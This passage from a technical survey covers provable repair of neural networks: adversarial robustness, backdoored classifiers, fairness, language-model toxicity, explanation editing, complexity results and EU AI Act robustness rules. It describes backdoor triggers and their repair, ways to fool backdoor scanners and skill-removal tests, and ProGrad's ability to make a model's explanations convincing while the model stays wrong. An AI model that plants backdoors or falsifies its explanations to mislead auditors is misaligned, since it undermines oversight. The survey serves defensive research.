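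In the example of the 3s and 7s, suppose an attack raises the score of a new 3 from −2 to 1.92. If the system keeps the patch it chose for the clean picture, the score falls to −0.08 and the label is still "3". But if the system receives only the altered picture, the original network labels it "7". A patch for 7s that adds 2 would then raise the score to 3.92, further toward the wrong label. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect altered inputs and recover their true labels. Protecting unseen pictures would then depend on that detector, which an attacker could also target.

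Their results on CIFAR-10 photographs are what one would expect if the choice of patch revealed the answer. The two networks, VGG19 and ResNet18, label 93.4% and 88.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly. After repair, exactly the same percentages withstood AutoAttack, whether PatchPro had used 50 photographs or 1,000 and whether ε was 4/255 or 8/255. So every photograph that the networks classified correctly also withstood the attack.

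The CIFAR-10 repairs are also unproven. DeepPoly's bounds become too loose in deep networks, so PatchPro works on the features near the end of the network instead of the pixels. It attacks the neighbourhood of an image many times, records the features of the altered images and trains the patch on the smallest box that contains them. An image that the attacks missed may have features outside the box. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, although in their abstract they promise provable repair in all cases on several high-dimensional datasets. Of the datasets they used, only the digits are both high-dimensional and provably repaired.

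The indicator makes more sense for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There the specification covers a known range of distances, angles and speeds, so the system can check from its sensors whether the patch applies. PatchPro repaired all 35 networks that break requirement 2, in 21 seconds each on average, and none of the 5,000 test inputs got different advice. Each patch was as large as the original network. Decoupled networks changed the advice for 89% of the inputs and REASSURE for 85%. The REASSURE figure is surprising, because its patches should leave distant regions alone if their borders are steep enough. (Requirement 2 is the one that turned out to be mistaken.)

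### Moving the features instead of the last layers

Guidotti and Leofante froze the early layers of their network and changed the last one. Ma, Wang and colleagues argue in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (2025) that large changes to the last layers distort the boundaries between classes for every image. Their method, ProRepair, therefore keeps those layers fixed and changes the earlier ones, so that a faulty input's features move to where the last layers already give the right answer.

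For a single input, the repair has three steps:

1. Draw a small box around the input's features and calculate whether the last layers give the right answer everywhere in it.
2. If not, move the centre of the box to the point inside it that looks most favourable, and check again. Repeat until the whole box is correct.
3. Train the earlier layers by gradient descent until the input's features fall inside the box.

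For example, the cat picture from 2019 has a cat score of x₁ − x₂ and a dog score of x₂ − x₁. An attack has changed its features to (0.4, 0.8), so the label is "dog". With boxes that extend 0.1 in each direction, the centre moves to (0.5, 0.7), then (0.6, 0.6), then (0.7, 0.5). In the last box x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at most 0.6, so the cat score is never below the dog score. ProRepair would then train the earlier layers to turn the altered picture into features near (0.7, 0.5). The rule that separates cats from dogs stays the same, but other pictures may change label because their features can move too.

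For a region, ProRepair combines this with a search for counterexamples. It calculates bounds on the network's output over the region, uses them to guess the worst input, and repairs the network on that input if it is faulty. Then it splits the region in two along the input variable that seems to matter most, and repeats the process on each piece not yet proved correct. It gives up when there are more than 10,000 pieces. The last check covers every piece, so any network it returns provably meets the specification.

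Because it relies on bounds and not on linear regions, ProRepair also works with smooth activation functions.

### Backdoors: fifty proved images and thousands of measured ones

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training so that the network gives a chosen label to any image containing a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. Ma and colleagues repaired backdoored ResNet18 (about 11 million parameters) and VGG networks on four image datasets. They gave each method 50 images with the trigger and their correct labels. This assumes that someone has already noticed the backdoor, and finding an unknown one is much harder.

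The table gives their results for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a simple BadNets-type backdoor. SEAM and I-REPAIR offer no proof, and both also received clean images amounting to 1% of the training data. Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio introduced I-REPAIR in 2022.

| Method | The 50 images correct | Other triggered images correct | Ordinary images correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 12.1% | 93.6% | – |
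| ProRepair | 100% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 1.2 seconds |
| Decoupled network | 100% | 36.6% | 92.4% | 5,617 seconds |
| Architecture-preserving repair | 100% | 30.2% | 92.9% | 1,748 seconds |
| SEAM | 96% | 41.3% | 44.0% | 6.6 seconds |
| I-REPAIR | 78% | 57.0% | 84.8% | 3.6 seconds |

ProRepair is by far the fastest of the provable methods and generalises best, though in this case it loses somewhat more accuracy than the other two. Over the 24 combinations of network, images and attack in the main comparison, it lost 1.9 points of accuracy on average and correctly labelled about 73% of the other triggered images. Its results were weakest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When the trigger was a faint image blended into the whole picture, it correctly labelled only about 30% of the other triggered images in that dataset.

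The proof adds very little here because it covers only 50 images, and anyone can check those by running the network on them. Users care about the thousands of other images with the trigger, and for these ProRepair has only a measured success rate, as SEAM and I-REPAIR do. ProRepair's advantage in this test therefore comes from a better choice of layers to change.

Repairs also generalise more easily against backdoors than against adversarial attacks. Every triggered image contains the same pattern, so a correction learned from 50 of them can apply to the rest. An adversarial attack calculates a new change for each image and each version of the network.

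### How large a neighbourhood can a proof cover?

Ma and colleagues also repaired networks on neighbourhoods of single images, at first allowing only a few pixel values to change. When 16 pixels of a digit image can vary, the region has 65,536 corners, and the architecture-preserving method of Tao and colleagues must handle all of them. That method took more than 12,000 seconds on average, failed in two of 20 cases and reduced accuracy by up to 20 points. ProRepair succeeded in all 20 cases, taking under a second for each.

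On CIFAR-10, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts when 20 input values could vary and in 41 of 50 when 160 could. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so even with 160, an attacker could change only about 5% of them.

In a final test, ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 networks when every pixel of a digit could vary, but only by up to 0.001. That is about a quarter of the smallest step that many image files can store, so an attacker could not save such a small change in one of those files. Goodfellow and colleagues had used changes 250 times as large in 2014. PatchPro's proofs covered neighbourhoods with an ε of up to 0.3, but its task was easier because each patch has to work for only one neighbourhood, while ProRepair uses the same weights for every input.

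ProRepair works better on regions with few variables. It repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks that Ma and colleagues tested on requirement 2, in 4.4 seconds on average, while the architecture-preserving method repaired eight. (According to Katz and colleagues, one of the 36 already met the requirement.) Because ACAS Xu has no public test data, Ma and colleagues did not measure locality, meaning how far the advice changed in other situations. The results for decoupled networks above show that this change can be very large.

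The ProRepair paper identifies the verifier as the main limit. When the verifier's bounds are too loose, ProRepair keeps splitting the region and may never finish the proof, even if the network is already correct.

### Unequal treatment as a region specification

Fairness can be defined much like local robustness, by requiring that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or race, get the same decision. A region then contains everyone with similar values for the other attributes and any value for the protected one. ProF, a repair method from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), uses interval bounds to handle such regions.

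Suppose a lender approves a loan when the score, income − 0.4 × group − 0.5, is above zero, where group is 0 or 1 and income is on a scale from 0 to 1. For incomes from 0.7 to 0.8, the score lies between −0.2 and 0.3. An applicant with an income of 0.7 is approved in group 0, with a score of 0.2, and refused in group 1, with a score of −0.2. Reducing the weight on group from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the lower bound to 0.1, which proves that every applicant in this income range is approved, whatever their group.

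As with images, the proof covers only inputs inside the region. At an income of 0.55, which lies outside it, the repaired rule still approves an applicant in group 0 and refuses one in group 1. Only setting the weight on the protected attribute to zero removes the difference everywhere. In a real network even that may not be enough, because other attributes, such as a person's address, can reveal the protected one.

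### Searching for better weights without a proof

Many recent repairs do not attempt a proof. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, present a method called SHARPEN that first looks for the neurons responsible for a fault and then searches for better weights for them:

1. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the wrong output, using Shapley values. These come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants.
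2. Select the layers, and then the neurons within them, whose contributions differ most between faulty and normal behaviour.
3. Draw many random sets of changes to the weights of these neurons, and score each set by how well it removes the fault, preserves accuracy and keeps the changes small.
4. Draw the next sets around the best ones, and repeat.

The search doesn't require gradients or a particular activation function. Sun and colleagues tested it on all three kinds of fault. The figures are averages.

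| Fault | Network | Reduction in the fault | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 98.73% | −0.95% |
| Backdoors | ResNet18, traffic signs | 99.97% | +4.67% |
| Adversarial examples | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 95.00% | −0.66% |
| Adversarial examples | ResNet18, traffic signs | 99.80% | −0.37% |
| Unfairness | Networks of four and six layers | 78.05% | −1.84% |

These numbers look better than ProRepair's, but they measure something different. For attacks, SHARPEN counts how often the network gives the label the attacker wanted, so if the attacker wants "airplane" and the repaired network calls a cat a dog, the attack counts as defeated. Ma and colleagues count a repair as successful only if the label is correct, which they point out is a stricter test.

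The closest comparison between ProRepair and SHARPEN is on a ResNet18 that classifies German traffic signs. ProRepair's repaired networks correctly labelled 98.4% of the triggered signs not used in the repair for the BadNets backdoor and 89.8% for the blended one, and lost 0.1 and 1.3 points of accuracy respectively. SHARPEN's 99.97% reduction covers these two backdoors and a third, and its repair used 1,000 images, compared with 50 for ProRepair. Its 4.67% accuracy gain was possible only because its network started below about 96%, whereas ProRepair's networks started above 98%. Neither method proves anything about triggered images that it did not use, so these results do not show whether a proof makes a backdoor repair better or worse.

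SHARPEN finds the faulty neurons in a backdoored network by comparing it with a clean copy from before the attack, but anyone who has that copy could use it instead of repairing the network.

A 78% reduction in unfairness leaves some of it in place, and nobody knows which applicants it still affects. An interval proof identifies a set of people who are certain to get equal treatment, but that set may include few of the people who apply. SHARPEN's measure reflects all the applicants in the test data, so a lender would want both the proof and the measure.

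### Attacks designed after the repair

An adaptive attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. Sun and colleagues repaired the network using some of the successful adversarial examples they had collected, then tested it on the rest. They made all of these examples before the repair, so the reduction of 95% or more doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who uses the repaired network's weights to make new ones.

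An attacker who knows that a repair comes with a proof will look for images that the proof does not cover.

| Attacker's next step | Stopped by a proof for listed images? | Stopped by a proof for neighbourhoods? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same altered images again | Yes | Yes |
| Alter the same pictures differently, within ε | No | Yes |
| Make larger changes, or rotate the picture | No | No |
| Choose a picture outside the list | No | No |
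| Use a different backdoor trigger | No | Only if the change stays within ε |

The last two rows matter most in practice. A camera on a car never records exactly the same image of a stop sign twice, so nearly every image it takes lies outside the stored neighbourhoods. The proof is much more useful when an attacker cannot choose a new starting point, for example when a system must recognise a fixed set of digital images.

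### Training a robust network from the start

Critics of repair can reply that it is better to train a robust network in the first place. Adversarial training, which adds freshly altered images to the training data, doesn't require knowing which picture an attacker will start from. In the tests by Chi and colleagues, the adversarial training method TRADES protected 44.9% of unseen digits at an ε of 0.1 after training on 50 pictures, and 67.8% after training on 1,000. The older provable repairs protected at most 9.2%. TRADES also had no indicator giving it information about the clean picture.

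But it was unreliable with so little data. With an ε of 0.3, it protected no unseen digits on the convolutional network and reduced the smallest digit classifier's accuracy to chance. On CIFAR-10 it protected less than 7% of photographs. Its training time rose steeply with the number of pictures to repair, which suggests that it trained only on those pictures, not on the full set of 50,000.

With full training data, adversarial training does far better. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) correctly classified 74% of CIFAR-10 test photographs under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255. That is lower than PatchPro's 88.3% and 93.4%, but this network must classify each altered photograph without any information about the original.

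Certified training goes further by using bounds like DeepPoly's while training on the whole dataset. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023) proved local robustness for 93.4% of unseen digits with an ε of 0.3, and the network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly. Each new digit still needs its own proof, but the network needs no further repair. Such a proof also works when the system sees only the altered picture. If the network gives the same label to every picture within ε of the one it receives, and the original is at most ε away, the original must get that label too.

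The loss of accuracy is much larger for photographs. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the same method proved robustness for 35.1% of test photographs, and accuracy on unaltered ones fell to 52.4%. An owner who already has a network with 93% accuracy is unlikely to accept that, and may not have the training data. ProRepair needs only 50 faulty images and about two seconds, so it is more practical for a known backdoor. The evidence for robust training is stronger when attacks can start from any picture.

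## Since 2024: model size, hardness results and language models

Since 2024, researchers have repaired much larger networks than before, including a few language models, but the models people use every day are larger still. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has a version with 405 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the sizes of their strongest models.

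### How large are the repaired networks?

The table lists repairs that came with a proof. The figure for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, comes from *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022). Their method used an SMT solver to search for new weights and could handle networks with up to a few hundred parameters. The largest network with a proof about a region of inputs is an image classifier repaired in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024).

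| Year | Network | Parameters | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Robot arm | 25 | Every input |
| 2021 | ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Ten two-dimensional slices |
| 2021 | Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from clear to foggy digits |
| 2021 | SqueezeNet (photographs) | 727,626 | 752 photographs |
| 2021 | AlexNet (photographs) | About 60 million | Regions of features for 50 photographs |
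| 2022 | Small classifiers | A few hundred | Regions around inputs |
| 2024 | ACAS Xu with patches | About 13,000, plus the patch | A whole five-dimensional region |
| 2024 | Classifier of small photographs | 51.9 million | Tiny regions around 50 photographs |
| 2025 | ResNet18 with a backdoor | About 11 million | 50 images |
| 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B (language model) | About 1.7 billion | Explanations for 200 sentences |
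| 2026 | BERT (text classifier) | About 110 million | 50 or 105 texts |

(The AlexNet row depends on REASSURE, the patching method of Fu and Li. Tao and Thakur dispute its guarantee and cite earlier work from their own group as showing that the method is unsound.)

The largest network repaired with a proof covering whole regions of inputs grew about two-million-fold between 2010 and 2024, but Llama 3.1 is still almost 8,000 times as large. Llama 3.1 is only about 240 times as large as the largest network repaired with a proof covering a list of inputs. However, a proof of that kind is much less useful, because anyone can check the listed inputs by running the repaired network on them.

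Proofs about listed inputs and proofs about regions scale differently. To repair a listed input, a solver needs only the values that reach the layer it may change, which one run of the network supplies. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so a proof has to bound what every layer can do to all of them at once. Tao and Thakur took their test networks from the 2022 international verification competition but had to leave out VGG16, a photograph classifier with about 138 million parameters, because computing these bounds ran out of memory.

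### Why repair looks harder than verification

Computers get faster, so a gap in size might close by itself. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives reasons to expect that it won't close easily. The argument compares two questions:

1. In verification the parameters are fixed, and the question is whether some input breaks the requirement. If someone supplies such an input, running the network on it confirms the fault. Finding one is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Katz and colleagues showed.
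2. In repair the question is whether some parameters exist that are good for every input. If someone supplies the parameters, confirming them takes a complete verification, which is already a hard problem.

Repair therefore requires a change to the network that works for every input the specification covers, just as a chess puzzle may require a first move for White that works against every reply. Problems of this form, "there is a change such that for every input", belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is at the first level, where problems need only the "there is" part.

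Repair is also difficult because unknown parameters in different layers multiply one another. In a deep network these products grow with each layer, and the constraints become polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Wurm places repair with parameters that can take any real value in a class called ∃∀ℝ, which has the same "there is, for all" form but allows polynomials.

Wurm studies a different question, whether a small fault in the stored parameters could make a network produce a forbidden output. To isolate the effect of multiplication, the proof uses networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification is a linear program. Allowing the parameters to vary, however narrowly, makes the problem as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations in real numbers (the class ∃ℝ).

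Wurm proves only upper bounds for repair itself. In the table, a problem "in" a class is no harder than the hardest problems in that class, and a problem "complete" for a class is exactly as hard as them.

| Question about a ReLU network | Proved | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a bad input exist? | NP-complete | – |
| Do good parameters exist on a finite grid of values? | In Σ₂ᵖ | Completeness, which Wurm conjectures |
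| Do good parameters exist among all real numbers? | In ∃∀ℝ | Completeness, which Wurm conjectures |
| Can a small fault in the parameters cause a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete | The case where the network uses each parameter only once |
| Does a trigger made of listed pixel values exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | – |
| Does a trigger made of any real values exist? | In Σ₂ᵖ | Whether it is as hard as the row above |

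Repair is at least as hard as verification, because repair with no changes allowed amounts to verifying the original network. No one has proved that it is harder. Cohen and Stricman stated in 2022 that repair is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but gave no proof, and Wurm treats the question as open.

The difference between a grid and all real numbers matters in practice because computers round weights, so a deployed network always lies on a grid. Repair tools mostly search among real numbers and then round, so, as Wurm points out, they solve a different problem from the one the user has.

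### Backdoor detection

The firmest of these results at the second level concerns backdoors. Wurm defines backdoor detection as deciding, for a given patch of the image and a given list of pixel values, whether there is a pattern that makes the network assign the attacker's label to every image carrying it. This problem again has the form "there is, for all", and Wurm proves that it is complete for the second level.

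No scanner can therefore answer the question with only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists don't expect. Scanners have to search through possible triggers as well as check each one. Many search by gradient descent, which lets pixel values be any real number. Wurm constructs a clean network that such a search wrongly flags as backdoored. The network's one input pixel should be 0 or 1, and neither value works as a trigger, but the meaningless value 0.5 does.

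Wurm's definition excludes a trigger that works on only 99% of images. That success rate would be enough for actual attackers, so the theorem describes a more idealized problem than real attacks pose. It is still relevant to repairs such as ProRepair, which start from images already known to carry the trigger.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A complexity class describes a problem's hardest cases, and the cases engineers meet may be much easier. Wurm makes this point about backdoors, and repair is a clear example. Repair becomes a linear program over a finite list of corners if only one layer can change, so that no two unknown weights multiply each other, and the borders between linear regions stay fixed. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten slices of an ACAS Xu network this way in 21 seconds.

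Such restrictions rule out some repairs, and the list of corners can become too long to be practical. Cohen and Stricman avoided the restrictions, kept the products and gave the whole formula to a general solver. The solver's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which explains why they stopped at a few hundred parameters.

### Bounds that contain the unknown weights

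Tao and Thakur's method, PREPARED, avoids both the corners and the products by settling for an over-approximation. A verifier normally calculates bounds on a network's output as plain numbers. In PREPARED the bounds are expressions that contain the unknown weights:

1. Choose the last few layers for repair, and calculate the range of each number that enters the first of them.
2. Treat that layer's weights as unknowns. If an input lies between l and u, its product with a weight w is at most the larger of w·l and w·u. Two linear constraints express this: the upper bound must be at least w·l and at least w·u.
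3. Do the same for each ReLU. The upper bound on its output must be at least zero and at least the upper bound on its input. For the lower bound, use a fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, of the lower bound on the input.
4. In later layers, keep the weights and change only the constants, so that unknowns never multiply each other.
5. Require the final bounds to lie within the allowed range, and let a linear program find the smallest change.

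For f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the requirement f(x) ≤ 3.5, let w replace the inner weight 2. Since x is at most 3, the first ReLU is at most 3w. With the fraction in step 3 set to zero, the lower bound on the second ReLU is zero. The upper bound on f is then 3w, and the largest w that satisfies 3w ≤ 3.5 is 7/6.

The repaired function's largest value is 1.5, at x = 3, well below the 3.5 that would have been enough. The original value there was 4. The smallest sufficient change to this weight would set it to 11/6, a change one fifth the size of PREPARED's. PREPARED changes the weight more because its bound combines worst cases that never occur together. "Minimal" here means the smallest change that these bounds can prove correct. A repair may still exist even if the linear program has no solution.

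In return, the method is fast. The 2022 competition supplied 423 cases, each pairing a network with a requirement it violated. PREPARED repaired the network in every case within 45 seconds, while two methods that alternated between repair and verification succeeded in 185 and 117 cases with a limit of ten minutes per case. When a network had to meet all its requirements together, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. Tao and Thakur could not measure how these repairs affected accuracy, because the competition supplies no data for testing it. This is a serious omission, since a repair can satisfy many requirements by making the network useless.

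They did measure accuracy on two image classifiers, which they repaired around 50 foggy photographs each.

| | First classifier (CIFAR-10) | Second classifier (TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.2 million | 51.9 million |
| Allowed change per pixel | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
| Photographs proved robust | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Accuracy on test images | 79.2% before, 75.3% after | 28.9% before, 28.2% after |
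| Test images proved robust | 75.8% before, 71.5% after | 20.5% before, 16.8% after |
| Time | 88 seconds | 11 minutes |

A loop built on certified training also proved all 50 photographs in both cases and took less time, but it reduced the first classifier's accuracy to 57.1% and the second's to 20.2%.

The regions are extremely small. The first classifier's region around a photograph contains infinitely many real-valued inputs, but the photograph itself is the only one that can be stored in an image file that records brightness in steps of 1/255. In the second classifier's regions, each pixel's brightness can change by one step.

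### From images to text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have attention layers that mix the numbers for each token with those for other tokens. Ordinary layers with weights and activation functions then process the result. Attention involves exponentials and divisions, so methods that depend on linear pieces don't apply to the whole network.

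PREPARED can still change a transformer's last layers if another tool supplies the ranges in step 1. Tao and Thakur repaired a 12-layer BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They required the model to keep the right label for 66 reviews when the numbers in their embeddings change by up to 0.0001. After 16 minutes the proof succeeded for all 66, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%.

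The repair was small, however. The verifier could already prove 60 of the 66 cases before the repair, and some of the other six may also have been correct, since this verifier can fail to prove cases that are true. Tao and Thakur had to choose reviews that the verifier could handle.

Hsu and colleagues used WARP to correct actual mistakes made by text classifiers. WARP solves a series of optimisation problems to change one layer near the end of the classifier. The misclassified texts came from a collection that attackers had altered, for example by swapping words. In all four tests, WARP corrected the classification of every text on the list. The table compares WARP with LoRA, a low-rank form of fine-tuning, applied to the same layer.

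| Classifier and task | Texts to repair | Ordinary texts correct: before / WARP / LoRA | Other altered texts correct: before / WARP / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 | 98.2% / 91.4% / 97.5% | 22.3% / 69.0% / 56.7% |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 | 98.5% / 92.7% / 98.0% | 23.2% / 64.7% / 60.0% |
| DistilBERT, inference | 47 | 99.2% / 83.8% / 97.0% | 37.4% / 44.1% / 32.3% |
| BERT, inference | 50 | 99.0% / 86.2% / 99.0% | 39.3% / 47.9% / 40.6% |

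In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On new altered texts, the repaired models still did worse than random guessing between the two possible answers, and they got about one in seven ordinary texts wrong. LoRA reduced accuracy on ordinary texts far less, but it left between 8% and 55% of the listed mistakes uncorrected.

WARP also protects a second list, of 200 or 800 texts that the classifier must continue to label correctly, and all of these kept their labels. Without that list, accuracy on ordinary texts fell to almost zero, so WARP's locality depends heavily on examples that the user supplies.

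Hsu and colleagues also give each repaired text a proven radius within which its label can't change. They calculate it by dividing the gap between the right label's score and the next-highest score by twice an upper limit on how fast that gap can change. The radius applies to the numbers entering the repaired layer, but nobody has shown which changes of wording stay inside it.

### Repairing an explanation

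Tao and Thakur moved on to language models with more than a billion parameters in 2025. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* describes their second method, ProGrad, which controls the explanation of an answer. Integrated gradients, a common technique, gives every word a score for how much it contributed to the answer. ProGrad changes the parameters to bring these scores close to chosen values, and it keeps the pattern of active nodes fixed so that a linear program can compute the changes.

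One test of ProGrad used up to 200 film reviews that a small model had misjudged, and required the small model's word scores to match those of a larger model from the same family. ProGrad satisfied every constraint, in 9 or 10 minutes for Llama-3.2-1B and about half an hour for Qwen3-1.7B. Fine-tuning satisfied at most 67% of them, even with the best settings found.

Qwen's accuracy rose from 85.9% to about 88%, but Llama's stayed near 60%, not far above guessing, although its explanations for the listed reviews now provably resembled those of a better model. A model can therefore give convincing explanations, backed by a proof, and still often be wrong. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with the interpretation of a model. This is a risk for auditors who rely on word scores.

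### Toxic text

A classifier has one right label for each text, but a model that writes text can continue a prompt in countless acceptable ways. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, turn this into a problem that a solver can handle. They use a separate program that gives any text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and repair the model one token at a time:

1. Let the model continue a prompt, always with its highest-scoring token, until the toxicity score passes a threshold.
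2. Leave out each of the last few tokens in turn. The one whose removal lowers the toxicity score most is the token to repair.
3. Try the model's other likely tokens in that place, and sort them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. Change the model's last layer so that an acceptable token beats the toxic ones by a set margin.
5. Generate the text again. Undo the change if the toxicity score has risen, and otherwise move on to the next toxic token.

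Step 4 is exact because the last layer only multiplies and adds. Suppose the numbers reaching it are (1, 2). An insult has weights (1, 0.5) and scores 2, while a neutral word has weights (0.5, 0.5) and scores 1.5. The smallest change that puts the neutral word ahead by 0.1, measured by the sum of squares, gives the insult weights (0.94, 0.38) and the neutral word (0.56, 0.62). Their scores are then 1.7 and 1.8. The model uses these weights in every text, so the repair can also affect sentences in which the first word was harmless. (FORGE restricts the changes further to limit this.)

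The certificate for such a repair covers one position in the continuation of one prompt, and it assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Chatbots often choose tokens at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If the neutral word's score is 0.1 higher than the insult's, the insult is still about 90% as likely to be chosen. Step 5 also accepts a change that leaves the text exactly as toxic as before.

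Hsu and colleagues report that FORGE reduced bias and toxicity more than fine-tuning did on five openly available language models, with little loss in the ability to predict ordinary text. Like the backdoor repairs, this result is empirical. They describe FORGE as the first provable repair of generative language models, but Tao and Thakur had enforced constraints on two such models a year earlier, so the claim holds only for repairs of the text a model writes.

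### Changing stored facts without a proof

Developers more often change language models by knowledge editing, which replaces one stored fact with another. An edit might make a model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The best-known methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, treat certain layers as a memory in which one pattern of numbers retrieves another. They calculate a change in the weights that makes the same pattern retrieve the new fact.

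Knowledge editing resembles single-layer repair, but its aim is different. An editor needs an old fact and a new one to replace it, and toxic behaviour has no single replacement. The WARP paper classes knowledge editing as heuristic, with no formal guarantee of correctness. Editors instead test whether the edit worked, whether it carries over to rephrased questions and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. *REPAIR*, a 2025 paper on an editing method, uses such tests and warns that edits may spill over into unrelated behaviour or weaken a model's safety constraints.

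FORGE allows a fairly direct comparison of repair with and without a certificate, because its users can replace the solver in step 4 with a method adapted from the knowledge editor AlphaEdit. That method limits side effects by avoiding changes in directions that matter for a sample of neutral text, but it gives no certificate for individual prompts. Both versions clearly beat fine-tuning, but which of them did better depended on the model, so the certificate brought no consistent advantage in measured behaviour.

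### Can anyone prove that a skill is gone?

Safety researchers also edit models to remove abilities, then test whether those abilities are gone. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that no fixed procedure with finitely many tests can establish that an ability is gone across a whole region if the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

The reason is easy to see with three ReLUs:

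ReLU(x − 0.1) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.3)

This function is zero up to x = 0.1, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.2 and is zero again from x = 0.3 onwards. Tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 return only zeros. A narrower spike can fit between the test inputs however many the tester chooses. Uddin and colleagues built a network that passed 40,401 tests, and their solver still found an input on which the removed skill worked. They also found three such cases among 160 ordinarily trained networks with four or five inputs. The regions where the skill survived in those three were so small that two million random inputs missed them. Ordinary users would probably never hit one either, but an attacker with access to the weights can search for one.

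Their alternative is to prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another throughout a region. An exact solver did this for a transformer that represents each of six tokens by eight numbers, over every possible sequence of tokens. With twelve numbers per token and a little noise in the embeddings, the solver exceeded its five-minute limit even on a simpler transformer. Over-approximation worked for a standard two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per token. The proof that the skill stays removed holds for changes of up to 0.0091 in the embeddings, and an attack first succeeded at 0.03. Swapping a single token moves an embedding about 324 times as far as the proof covers, so the guarantee for this larger model doesn't extend to a changed word.

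Uddin and colleagues also measured the side effects of steering, a popular edit that adds fixed amounts to a model's internal numbers. On a toy network, stronger steering shrank the region in which the skill meant to be kept provably survived, from a radius of 0.0996 to 0.0656, and eventually destroyed the skill. On a transformer, no strength of steering removed one skill while keeping the other, but switching off the parts responsible for the unwanted skill did.

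### No formula for harmful or honest text

These experiments involve only skills with exact definitions, such as adding two numbers or detecting that a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities have no such definition, and that people disagree about whether a given output is harmful. Tao and Thakur say that safety properties for chatbots, for example, may be impossible to state formally.

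Specifications for language models lack both a defined set of inputs and a defined set of allowed outputs. A box around an embedding is easy to describe, but the set of all ways to ask how to make a poison is not a box, and two such requests may have no words in common. Allowed outputs are hard to define because the same sentence can be acceptable or harmful depending on who reads it. The fatal dose of a drug, for example, is useful information for a nurse but dangerous for someone in despair. Honesty is also hard to define, because the truth of a sentence such as "The shop is open" can change from day to day, and a speaker can mislead people using only true statements.

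A toxicity score replaces the missing definition with a program that a solver can use. Any guarantee then holds only as far as the score is right. If the program gives a low score to a politely worded slander, FORGE has nothing to repair, and if it gives a high score to a history lesson that quotes an insult, FORGE may suppress the lesson. Tao and Thakur mention simpler proxy properties and specifications learned from data as possible ways forward, and both have the same weakness. (Software is an easier target, since people can often state exactly what a program should do, even when an AI system wrote it.)

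Researchers might instead write specifications about a model's internal workings, for example that a mechanism for deception never becomes active. They would first need to identify every mechanism that can produce deception, and nobody has done this for a large model.

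## Since 2023: laws, standards and proposals that ask for evidence about trained models

Regulators have mostly asked for weaker evidence than a proof. The EU AI Act of 2024 relies on tests and documents, and a White House accord of September 2026 relies on outside auditors. An international standard and European work on certifying aircraft both include formal proof, but only a group of research proposals makes it the central demand. The AI Act requires companies to fix faulty systems but lets them choose the method.

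### Robustness in the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Annex I lists laws on products, such as lifts, that may use AI as a safety component.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and resolve attacks that use poisoned training data or adversarial examples.

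The law therefore names the fault that revived interest in repair, but it does not specify how large a change to an image a classifier must withstand. A verifier needs that number, and the benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage may eventually supply it. Nolte et al. (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine learning research.

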